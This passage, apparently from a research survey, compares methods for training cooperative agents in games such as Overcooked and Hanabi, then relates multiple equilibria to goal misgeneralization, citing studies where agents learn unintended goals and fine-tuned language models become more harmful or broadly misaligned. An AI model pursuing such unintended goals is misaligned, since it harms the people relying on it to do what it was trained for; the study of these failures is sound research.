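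The runs weren't fully independent, because all ten agents drew on the same pool of positions, which might have nudged them toward the same plan. The added starts also raised self-play scores in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, so some of the improvement in cross-play may come from generally better play. A third group that started only from positions in its own past games would help separate the two effects. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that most of the gap in Forced Coordination came from unfamiliar positions.

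### The gaps that remain

The gap of 71 in Coordination Ring looks worse than it is. Cross-play scores doubled, and no pairing failed completely any more. The gap stayed large partly because some agents found faster strategies that scored around 300 points with their own partners. If self-play scores had stayed at 214, the gap would have been 16.

Unequal skill can create a gap between self-play and cross-play scores even when conventions don't clash. Suppose five agents score 300 in self-play and five score 220, and every mixed pair scores only 220. The self-play average is 260 and the cross-play average is 238, a gap of 22. But unequal skill can't be the whole explanation in Coordination Ring, where the cross-play average of 198 is lower than even the ordinary agents' self-play scores.

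Gessler and colleagues suspect that this kitchen has two equally good strategies. For Counter Circuit, they point to its size. An agent can encounter more positions there, and a pool of positions from ten agents may not contain enough of them.

Another experiment, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that agents can overcome most of the difficulty in Coordination Ring. The researchers trained partners that lost points for coming close to certain game states, which forced them to find other routes. The main agent trained with these partners and with copies of itself. In Coordination Ring, agents from separate runs averaged 316 points together and 333 with their own partners. The gap was larger in Counter Circuit, where they averaged 168 together and 246 with their own partners.

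That gap is larger than the 44 in the earlier experiment, but the cross-play score is also higher, at 168 compared with 140. The comparison is rough because the setups differ, but it shows why the gap is a poor measure by itself. An agent can have a small gap because it plays equally badly with everyone. A large gap is also hard to interpret by itself. Kang and colleagues measured a gap of 66 for ordinary self-play in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues measured 2. Both teams used the same kitchen, so the difference must come from how they trained their agents, not from the kitchen's conventions.

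Hanabi researchers had already treated unfamiliar situations as a separate problem. In *Off-Team Learning* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues divided the gap between self-play and cross-play scores by the self-play score, and used the result as a rough measure of how far cross-play takes agents from the situations they trained in. Other researchers read nearly the same number as a measure of incompatible conventions. The number alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so something else in the experiment has to rule one out.

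### OvercookedV2: when familiarity is not enough

In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has anything to tell the other. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to change that. Cooks see only the squares near them, the recipe varies at random, and only a cook close to an indicator can see which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

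They built three types of kitchen, each in a simple and a more complex version. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook, but pressing it loses points. Two cooks who trained together can avoid losing points by using a private code, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. Test-Time Protocol has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so cooks who did not train together can work out a code as they play. In Demo Cook, a cook can reveal the recipe by starting to make it, if the other cook understands why the first put that ingredient in the pot.

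The table gives average scores, and every column after the first shows cross-play. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues, who had language models write programs for these kitchens, as they did for Hanabi.

| Kitchen | Ordinary agents, own partner | Ordinary agents | Added starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 134 |
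| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 203 |

Adding starting positions helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook kitchen but left large gaps everywhere else. A cook who freezes in an unfamiliar position earns about zero, but an average of −81 means that pairs kept finishing dishes and delivering the wrong ones. Recordings of the games showed both failures, along with the codes on the counter.

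The failure of added starts is weaker evidence than it appears, because these agents have memory. A saved position records where everything is but not how it got there, so an agent that starts from one has an empty memory and gets no practice interpreting what a stranger did earlier in the game. Starting from a recorded history would be a fairer test of whether familiarity is enough.

Gessler and colleagues concluded that these kitchens needed fundamentally new methods. Yet Chirra and colleagues got the best cross-play scores in all six with programs written by general-purpose language models. The programs also did well in the Test-Time kitchens, where unfamiliar partners have to develop a code during the game. In the simple Grounded kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 points with their own partners and 137 with others. That is 16 points below what ordinary self-play agents earn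 with their own partners, which would make sense if the programs spend points on the button instead of relying on a private code.

Chirra and colleagues also gave each model the same tools and time, but told it either to score as high as possible in self-play or to work with independently written partners. With the first instruction, more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and larger gaps between those scores and their scores with independently written partners. Poor training can't explain this, because the gap grew with ability. The more capable models were better at exploiting arrangements that only their own partners shared. With the second instruction, they also coordinated better with independently written partners.

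### A test for distinct equilibria

These experiments suggest a way to check whether two trained pairs, A and B, have found equilibria that differ in ways that affect a new partner.

The researcher first checks that each pair is near an equilibrium of the original game by freezing one agent and training new partners for it, as suggested earlier for RPG. If a pair is far from equilibrium, its agents may fail with separately trained partners simply because they play badly. This check matters especially for agents trained on altered rewards. Many of the biased cooks that HSP produces would fail it, so they don't count as extra equilibria.

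The next step is to train each original pair on a wider range of situations. The researcher pairs A's agents with B's, saves the states they reach, and lets each original pair continue training on its own from those states. In games with hidden information, the saved states should include the history. Other methods, such as training across many kitchens, could also work. Afterwards, each agent should play with a copy of its partner from before the extra training. If they score lower than the original pair did, the extra training may have replaced the convention instead of making it more robust.

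Then the researcher pairs A's agents with B's again, in both combinations, because the two roles may differ. If they now do well, the earlier failure was due to brittleness. If they still fail, it is worth training a single new agent with a partner from each pair, without telling it which one it has. In the Button Game, such an agent would do perfectly with both. In the dinner game, it can do no better than 0.5 on average, since it has to choose a restaurant before learning anything about its partner. In a longer game, it might lose points early and then recover, which would mean that the conventions differ but an agent can tell them apart by observing its partner.

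Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, give a theoretical version of this last check. They group partners by best response and look for the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. Bob in the Button Game needs only one policy, which reads even bulbs as cats and odd bulbs as dogs, while a diner choosing between two restaurants needs two.

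When players have separate rewards, a cross-play score can be misleading. In the main stag hunt, a hare hunter earns more with a stag hunter than with another hare hunter, so the mixed pairing looks successful if judged by the hare hunter's score. A better test is whether either player would gain by switching strategies while the other keeps its own, and in this pairing each would.

Published methods usually judge whether agents are compatible, or how similar their strategies are, by comparing cross-play scores with self-play scores. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) counts two policies as compatible if they score at least as high in cross-play as in self-play, a standard that two agents of unequal skill can easily fail. Ni and colleagues divide two pairs' combined cross-play score by their combined self-play score to measure how similar their strategies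 are. Using average scores, this ratio is 0.36 for ordinary agents in Counter Circuit and 0.76 for those with added starts. In Forced Coordination, it rises from 0.69 to 0.97. Some of what the measure would count as a difference in strategy therefore disappears when agents train with added starts.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) sorts a population into conventions by clustering the rows of its cross-play table, and defines compatibility "in terms of return alone". In the Button Game, this could produce a separate convention for every button. That may do little harm when training an adaptive agent, which has to handle a brittle partner carefully whatever makes it brittle, but it would be a serious error when counting the game's equilibria.

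### Different behavior, same convention

Agents can also behave differently and still work well together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) mixed simulated drivers from five separate training runs, and the mixed groups succeeded about as often as drivers from a single run. A driver who brakes late and one who brakes early can share a road as long as each leaves the other enough room.

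This is a problem for methods that look for new equilibria by rewarding unusual behavior. In *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul warn that agents trained this way may learn only variations of one solution. In Overcooked, a cook could take a new route to the onions, or pause before every delivery, without its partner having to do anything differently.

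Similarity still predicts compatibility to some extent. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) found that cross-play scores rose almost linearly with a measure of similarity between the new partner's policy and the training partner's. This is expected, because an agent has already learned to play with a partner that acts like its old one. But a new partner can also act differently in ways that don't affect the agent's best response, and a measure of behavior counts those differences too.

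The same caution applies to the strategies that reward randomization finds. In Monster-Hunt, two pairs that wait for the monster in opposite corners look different and would fail if they swapped partners. But an agent that watches where its partner goes and joins it could hunt with a partner from either pair.

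## Does a more diverse training population help with unseen partners?

In ordinary self-play, an agent gains little from tracking its partner's movements, because the partner always follows the same plan. The usual remedy, as in RPG and HSP, is to train the agent with many partners without identifying the current one. An agent that learns to recognize its training partners by their actions may also be able to infer how an unfamiliar partner plays. This does not necessarily mean that more varied training partners are always better.

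Training with more diverse partners does not by itself guarantee that an agent will work better with unseen ones. Suppose that half of the training partners in a kitchen only load the pots and the other half only serve. An agent that always serves makes ten soups with a loader and none with a server, an average of five. An agent that watches for the first tenth of the game and then takes the job its partner isn't doing makes nine with either, so it learns to watch. But if the agent could make nine and a half soups by doing both jobs itself, it would learn to ignore its partner.

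With partners π₁ to π_K, the most that an agent can gain by identifying its partner is

(1/*K*) Σₖ max_π *J*(π, πₖ) − max_σ (1/*K*) Σₖ *J*(σ, πₖ),

where *J* is the expected return. The first term is what the agent would earn by playing the best response to each partner. The second is the most it can earn with a single policy σ that takes no account of how its partner has behaved so far. In the example the difference is 10 − 5 = 5 soups, well above the one soup that watching costs. If the agent can do both jobs itself, the difference is only half a soup. Differences between partners that don't affect the best response add nothing to it.

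### Building a partner population

Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in 2021, and most later methods build on it. The method trains several self-play policies from different random seeds and saves each one at the start, middle and end of its training. The final agent then trains with all these frozen policies. The different seeds are meant to produce partners with different conventions, and the early versions add weak partners.

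Luck determines whether the seeds supply different conventions. Teiletche and colleagues trained five populations of four self-play policies in a game where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. The policies in a population settled on 2.8 different landmarks on average, and in one population all four chose the same landmark. If each policy picked a landmark at random, the average would be 2.7, and a population would need 16 policies for a 95 per cent chance of covering all four landmarks.

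Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), trains the partners together and encourages them to differ by adding a bonus, η*H*(π̄), to the reward at each step. π̄ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities in the current situation, *H* is entropy and η sets the size of the bonus. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, the average is 50:50 and the bonus is high. But two partners that both choose at random earn the same bonus, so it also encourages erratic play.

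MEP also gives the final agent more practice with the partners it does worst with. In a typical setting with four partners, the worst pairing gets 40 per cent of the games and the best gets 10 per cent. MEP ranks the pairings only by score, so a partner too incompetent to score with anyone also gets extra games.

CoMeDi, the method introduced in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, looks for incompatible conventions. It trains partners one at a time, rewarding each for doing well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partner it is most compatible with. To discourage sabotage, it adds games in which the new partner starts with that earlier partner and switches at a random moment to playing with a copy of itself, and it counts only the rewards after the switch. A partner that sabotages the first part of the game must therefore continue from the damaged state. This remedy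 does not depend on hidden information, unlike the one for sabotage in Hanabi.

### Partners written as programs

The strongest recent evidence that varied training partners help comes from PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues published in October 2026. A language model describes more ways of playing a game than it needs and keeps the best. It then writes a program for each description and judges from recordings of the program's games whether it plays as described. An adviser model suggests corrections, and the language model makes up to five attempts at each program.

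The researchers trained an agent with four such programs and tested it in four games. Each game had four scripted test partners, which the researchers specified without language models and never showed to PopGen. The table gives results for Overcooked and for a version of the stag hunt, where agents can catch rabbits alone for 0.5 points or stags together for 2. A run's worst case is its lowest score across the four test partners.

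| Training partners | Overcooked, average | Overcooked, worst case | Stag hunt, average | Stag hunt, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play seeds | 63.4 | 0.0 | 1.21 | 1.04 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 40.5 | 0.0 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| MEP | 33.8 | 2.3 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| CoMeDi | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| PopGen's programs | 120.9 | 31.2 | 1.59 | 1.33 |

PopGen had the highest average and the highest worst case in all four games. In the stag hunt, its lead was large compared with the variation between its five runs. In Overcooked, it led CoMeDi by 35 points, with a standard error of about 30, and the lead came entirely from one test partner, a cook who loads the pots and starts them. With that partner, PopGen's agent scored 341 and CoMeDi's scored 81. With the other three, PopGen's agent averaged 47 and CoMeDi's averaged 88.

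The worst-case score in Overcooked also varied greatly, with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 45, so some runs still failed almost completely with one of the partners.

The comparison with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play has another weakness, which is that their training populations had not learned the game. When the researchers paired each of 20 self-play policies with itself in Overcooked, the pairs loaded onions but almost never served a soup. An agent trained with these policies rarely had to fetch an onion, and it stood by when a test partner waited for someone else to fetch one. The populations also lacked variety, but better training might have fixed both problems.

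An experiment on the number of partners avoids this difficulty, because all the partners came from PopGen. Each agent trained with eight partners, of which one, two, three, four, six or eight were distinct and any others were copies. With one or two distinct partners, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose, averaging up to 39. Adding a fourth distinct partner raised the average score by 34 per cent, and adding more made little difference. Four may be about enough for a kitchen with only a few jobs to share, and a game with more roles would probably need more.

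The programs' advantage over policies trained on generated rewards extended beyond Overcooked. It was widest in a foraging game, where the programs behaved as described in 61 per cent of test games and the trained policies in 13 per cent. A program specifies what to do in each situation. A trained policy may find some other way to earn its reward, and a small change in the reward may not change which action is best. Programs were also much faster to produce, taking about 8 seconds each to write, compared with 48 minutes to train a policy.

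The test partners were all specialists with simple rules, such as a cook who only serves. A language model asked for different ways of playing Overcooked naturally produces specialists too, and this similarity may have helped PopGen even though it had no access to the test partners.

### The most varied population did worst

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to cover the range of possible cooks systematically and got a worse agent, as they report in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, a paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*. They sorted teams by how often they picked up onions, picked up dishes and put ingredients in pots. They divided each count into ten ranges, which gave 1,000 combinations, and searched for the highest-scoring team in each.

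The researchers trained an agent with the resulting population and compared it with agents trained with four existing populations, including one from HSP, which trains partners on random hidden rewards. A fifth method, TrajeDi, rewards partners for different sequences of play. The results are averages over six kitchens.

| Population | Variation in skill | Variety of events | Loss when partners are swapped | Score with unseen partners |
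|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.4 | 7.5 | 11.8 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 17.0 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.3 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 0.51 |
| Systematic search | 4.8 | 10.3 | −8.6 | 0.24 |

The systematic search produced the widest variety of events and the lowest score with unseen partners. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between variety and score was −0.4, but it was 0.2 without the systematic search. The negative correlation therefore depends on one population, which is unusual in other ways, and does not show that variety is harmful in general.

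Its partners were all about equally skilled, while the others included half-trained policies. The search also started from a single trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, so its partners may have been very similar in ways the event counts didn't capture.

The fourth column shows how much the score fell when the researchers replaced the partner with another training partner halfway through a game, compared with keeping the same partner. A large fall suggests that the agent had adapted to the first partner and was still playing as if it were there. With the systematic population, the score rose slightly, which suggests that the agent had settled on one way of playing with everyone.

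Hedayatian and colleagues found that this loss predicted success better than variety did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. With five populations, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about 12 per cent of the time. An agent that noticed the swap and adjusted at once would lose nothing, so on this measure it would score no better than one that ignored its partners. Tang and colleagues had used a similar swap in Agar.io, but they treated a quick adjustment as success.

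The result still fits the earlier argument about when watching a partner helps. A larger range of event counts doesn't help if one way of playing does almost as well with all the partners, or if the agent can't learn to tell them apart. Ni and colleagues saw something similar in their signalling game, where a single guesser became more cautious as the pool of senders grew.

### Whose partners are in the test?

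Hedayatian and colleagues took their test partners from *ZSC-Eval*, the toolkit by Wang and colleagues. Each partner trained on the ordinary score plus randomly weighted rewards for game events. HSP builds its training partners in nearly the same way, so the test probably favours HSP, which has the highest score in the table.

Wang and colleagues compared their test with results from human partners in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, the test and the human results ranked five methods in the same order, with HSP first. In Coordination Ring, HSP came second in the test and third with people. Any favouritism was therefore small in these two kitchens. Other test partners were much less reliable. With self-play policies as the test partners in Counter Circuit, a method called COLE came first, although it came fourth with people.

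Comparisons can also be unfair because a researcher may put more effort into choosing the settings for a new method than for the old ones. *JaxAHT* (September 2026) presents a software library fast enough to tune every method thoroughly. It can train 300 copies of one agent on a single graphics processor in about two hours, compared with an estimated 202 hours for the older software.

For each method and task, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings, or all 90 for Fictitious Co-Play. They chose the best combination using a separate set of partners and trained five agents with it. All population-building methods had the same total number of training steps. The five tasks were two sizes of a foraging game, the Cramped Room and Coordination Ring kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

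No method came first in every task, but the strongest, Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and ROTATE, each came first in at least one. Fictitious Co-Play did well even though its limits had motivated many of the newer methods. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may not have controlled computation as carefully. Scores also varied widely with a method's settings, so a modest lead over an untuned rival is weak evidence that a method is better.

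ROTATE creates partners in response to the agent's current weaknesses. It alternates between training the agent and creating a new partner π′ with a large regret,

*J*(BR(π′), π′) − *J*(π, π′),

where π is the agent and BR(π′) is the best response to the new partner. Suppose the agent earns 20 points with a partner when the best response would earn 60. The regret is 40, and practice could help a lot. If nobody can earn more than 5 points with another partner and the agent already earns 5, the regret is zero and practice would be wasted. MEP's ranking by score would give that hopeless partner extra games. Regret can also reward a partner for sabotaging everyone except its own best response, so ROTATE calculates regret separately for individual game states to make this less likely.

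*JaxAHT*'s test partners include ordinary self-play policies, which resemble those of Fictitious Co-Play, and policies trained by CoMeDi. This may have helped both methods, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because two other methods that supplied test partners finished outside the top three and ROTATE finished in the top three without supplying any. The study did not include HSP or MEP, so it doesn't show whether random preferences produce better training partners than random seeds.

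*JaxAHT* also tested the idea that agents need to infer who their partner is. Two of its methods train part of the network to represent the partner. One of them, MeLIBA, did much better than ordinary PPO in the Overcooked kitchens. Neither method helped in the foraging game, and both did markedly worse in the small Hanabi game. The researchers attribute the difference to roles, since an Overcooked agent should act quite differently with a partner who carries onions than with one who delivers soup. Where the best response changes less, the extra training goal may only interfere with earning a high score.

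Varied partners may also help in a way that has little to do with inference, because some may be easier to learn with and the skills may carry over to a difficult partner. To set a standard for each test partner, the researchers trained a specialist agent with that partner alone. Some agents that had trained with other partners did better with that partner than the specialist did. The specialists trained for only 10 million steps, compared with at least 30 million for the other agents, which could account for some of the difference.

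### Varying the kitchen

Researchers can also vary the task instead of the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained a single Overcooked agent by self-play in a new kitchen every episode, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. A habit such as always using the left-hand pot is of little use when the pots are somewhere new each episode, so the agent should learn more general ways of sharing the work. It also practices in many different positions, which should help because unfamiliar positions cause many of the failures of ordinary self-play.

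The researchers kept the five standard kitchens out of training and used them as a test. The agent, CEC, scored higher in cross-play than agents trained in those kitchens by Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner's actions partly random and trains the agent to predict them. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half to play Counter Circuit and half to play Coordination Ring. With these players, CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. But people rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and more enjoyable to play with than E3T, and it collided with them least. The researchers suggest that it gives way more readily, which can lower its score. Extra training in one of the standard kitchens improved CEC's cross-play there but made it worse in new kitchens.

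Agents trained in varied environments may still need varied partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents on a grid must both reach one of two goals and stay there. The researchers moved the goals around during training and tested the agents with goals in new places. CEC did well with the new goal locations when its partner was familiar, but its score fell when the partner came from another training run.

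Varying the environment had not stopped the agents from forming conventions. One likely reason is that some arbitrary rules work in any layout. Two agents that both follow the rule "go to the goal further left" succeed wherever the goals are, but another pair could learn to go to the one further right. Moving the goals removes only conventions that depend on particular places.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CECP, varies both partners and environments. It trains six self-play agents across generated kitchens and saves each at three stages of training, as in Fictitious Co-Play. The final agent trains with these 18 partners across many kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. In the foraging task with new goals and new partners, CECP earned about twice as much reward as CEC.

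The researchers also tested six agents with 73 people in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. CECP had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than CEC, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and a method called PACE. People also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. This is the best evidence so far that training with both varied partners and varied kitchens helps agents work with real people. But the study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC in the earlier human study, so it is unclear whether CECP would beat it.

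It is also unclear how much of CECP's gain over CEC came from the added partners, because CECP also uses more computation, to train those partners first, and adds a prediction task. Removing that task clearly lowered its cross-play scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's team had already tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but a standard network did not perform well.

### Which kinds of variety help

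Some variety in training partners is much better than none. Wang and colleagues tested seven methods in a football game where three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper. They scored each agent as a fraction of what the best response would earn. Plain self-play scored 0.20 and E3T scored 0.66. The five methods that use populations scored between 0.75 and 0.81, with overlapping margins of error, so the choice of population mattered far less than having one at all.

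The amount of variety in a training population was also a poor guide to its quality in Zhang and colleagues' results. They measured how much the partners in each population disagreed about what to do in the same situation. CoMeDi's partners disagreed most, at 0.43, followed by MEP's at 0.34, Fictitious Co-Play's at 0.31 and CECP's at 0.30, yet CECP did best with people. The different kinds of variety among partners should therefore be considered separately.

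Training with partners of different abilities appears to teach an agent to judge a partner's ability and adjust to it. Zhang and colleagues could tell from CECP's internal activity whether its partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, with increasing accuracy as a game went on. They could not do this for CEC, which had trained without the saved partners. In one position in Coordination Ring, one pot needed one onion and a closer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, CECP tended to add an onion to the closer pot and leave the partner to add the last one. With a weak partner, it tended to finish the farther pot itself, so that at least one soup would cook.

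Adding weaker partners to the training population does less to prepare an agent for strong partners than for weak ones. Wang and colleagues divided their test partners by ability and found that all the methods came closer to the best possible score with the weaker half, and that larger populations helped less with the stronger half. They think the populations contained too few experts who played in different ways. Saving an expert's early versions adds beginners without adding another expert style.

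Training with partners that follow incompatible conventions helps if the game has several such conventions and the agent can tell which one a partner is using in time to respond. Wang and colleagues trained agents with populations of 12, 24 and 36, and a larger population made a clear difference only in kitchens with several recipes. In simpler kitchens, a small population may already require the agent to learn every useful response. This agrees with PopGen's plateau at four partners, and with Rahman and colleagues' idea of covering all the best responses with as few policies as possible. Searching for more partners than are needed to cover those responses adds computation and may make the agent's task harder.

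**Preferences.** Training with partners who have different preferences is useful when the people an agent will meet also have different preferences. HSP's mixed results with people are better evidence of how useful it is than HSP's lead in Hedayatian and colleagues' comparison, because the test partners there were much like the ones HSP trained with.

**Environments.** Of these, only varied kitchens have enabled an agent to work in a kitchen it has never seen. For an assistant that has to work in many homes, this may matter more than any refinement of the partner population. The case is weaker if the task never changes, since E3T scored higher with people after training in a single kitchen. Varying the environment also doesn't remove conventions that work in every environment, so the agent still needs partners who follow different ones.

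## Are distinct equilibria like distinct learned goals?

An agent that trains alone can also learn any of several policies that earn the same reward. AI safety researchers have studied a troubling case of this, in which the agent learns to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. This problem resembles that of multiple equilibria closely enough that results about one might seem to apply to the other.

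### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The reward had been correct, but in the training levels "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" required the same behavior.

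This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. Its learned goal is the outcome it competently pursues in new situations, which here is reaching the end of the level.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any learning system. They also require that the system could still do the intended task, so that inability doesn't count as a wrong goal. They define a goal as any task that the system's behavior can be seen as performing well, and several goals may fit the same behavior. This definition doesn't depend on finding a representation of the goal inside the network.

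### Where the two problems resemble each other

The comparison with equilibria that follows is original, and so are its worked examples.

In both problems, training may not determine which equilibrium agents reach or which goal they learn. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents scored about 24 points with their own partners whichever code they had learned. An agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the right also score the same as long as the coin stays where it is. The differences show only when someone swaps the partner or moves the coin.

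Chance can also determine which equilibrium or goal is learned. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's weights that perform equally well in training but differently in the test. Training may reach either one, depending partly on the network's built-in tendencies and partly on random effects such as its initial weights.

Distinct learned goals are more like equally good Hanabi conventions than like the stag and hare equilibria, one of which has a higher payoff. Two CoinRun agents with different goals can earn the same training reward, as can two Hanabi pairs whose conventions differ only in that the meanings of red and blue are swapped.

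### How much chance decides

The most direct evidence that a random seed can change a learned goal comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek's *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes, some to reach a yellow line and others a white one. They then offered each agent two new objects and recorded which it reached first. Within each experiment, the runs differed only in their seeds.

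When agents trained on the yellow line had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many went to the line and others to the gem, and most navigated as well as before. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. In mazes with black backgrounds, 100 agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's apparent preference for shape or colour came largely from which channel it had happened to use.

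Rarer outcomes turned up in larger samples. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained ten agents would probably not see such a case.

Chance doesn't always matter this much. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered agents a red line and a yellow gem, most chose the gem, and Langosco and colleagues report consistent behavior across seeds in their experiments. Different runs can also reach the same equilibrium. Two stag hunters who start at even odds end up hunting hare every time, and Other-Play's Hanabi agents consistently used rank hints to tell a partner to play. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't prove that a game has only one equilibrium, or that a reward can teach only one goal.

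More recent work focuses mainly on what an agent has learned before. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one kind of coloured shape in a maze and, in many cases, a second kind afterwards. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never trained on. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

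Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. A model given only the training history predicted the agents' choices well. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they did not measure the effect of chance.

Earlier training can also determine which motive a language model acts on when its later training fits more than one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading voyages. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the models trained on the charter documents followed the charter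 90 per cent of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time. Most settings had only one seed, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

Studies that fine-tune language models repeatedly have found that chance affects how strongly a behavior appears more than which behavior appears. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five models per setting, each with a different seed. In the most extreme case, a model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, but fine-tuning always made the models more harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) concerns models that start giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on narrow data, such as risky financial advice. Varying the learning schedule did not meaningfully change the outcome.

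Seeds can greatly affect abilities. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The networks predicted this text almost equally well. They then taught each network to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from different parts. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Networks with similar training scores can therefore be very different, but a network that gets an angle wrong isn't pursuing another goal. The 2023 maze study remains the best evidence that a seed alone can change a goal, though its mazes were extremely simple.

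### Two players can't split the difference

Suppose a red gem and a blue gem are each worth 1 point, and an agent can take only one. It earns 1 point whether it always takes red, always takes blue, or tosses a coin to choose. In general, an agent that picks at random between two optimal policies at the start of each episode is still optimal, because its expected reward is an average of two equal numbers.

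The two diners choosing between Luigi's and Fabio's can't do this. If each tosses a coin, they meet half the time and earn 0.5 on average. If each goes to Luigi's with probability *q*, they earn

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²,

which is 1 when *q* is 0 or 1 and falls to 0.5 in the middle. A pair that gradually changed from one restaurant to the other would have to pass through this dip. The diners could avoid it by both obeying the same coin toss, but strangers have no shared coin.

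Learned goals can come in degrees. Several of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had no preference between the two test objects and were fully capable of reaching either. Shah and colleagues saw an intermediate goal in a game where agents collect apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. An agent trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. It collected more shields than it needed, but it also collected some apples.

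Brown and Young's mathematical model shows how such a range can arise. An agent in the model gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training the agent to reach a red cross raises the cross's total value to a fixed target. Suppose the target is 4 and the agent learns about colour and shape equally fast. An agent that starts with no preferences ends with a value of 2 for red and 2 for cross. One that already values red at 3 from earlier training adds half a point to each feature, ending with 3.5 for red and 0.5 for cross.

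Both agents are equally good at reaching red crosses, and neither values rings or black. Offered a red ring and a black cross, the first agent has no preference, while the second is about 20 times as likely to choose the ring. The model makes the chance of choosing an object proportional to the exponential of its value, and the second agent values the ring 3 more than the cross, so the ratio is e³, or about 20. Any other pair of values for red and crosses that adds up to 4 would have worked just as well in training. The possible goals form a continuous line, and the starting point determines where on it the agent ends up. In the stag hunt the starting point also determines the outcome, but all hunters who start on the same side of the boundary reach the same equilibrium.

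### A small bonus removes one kind of tie

If the blue gem becomes worth 1.01 points, an agent that always takes red is no longer optimal. It can gain 0.01 points by changing its own behavior, and sufficiently thorough training should teach it to do so.

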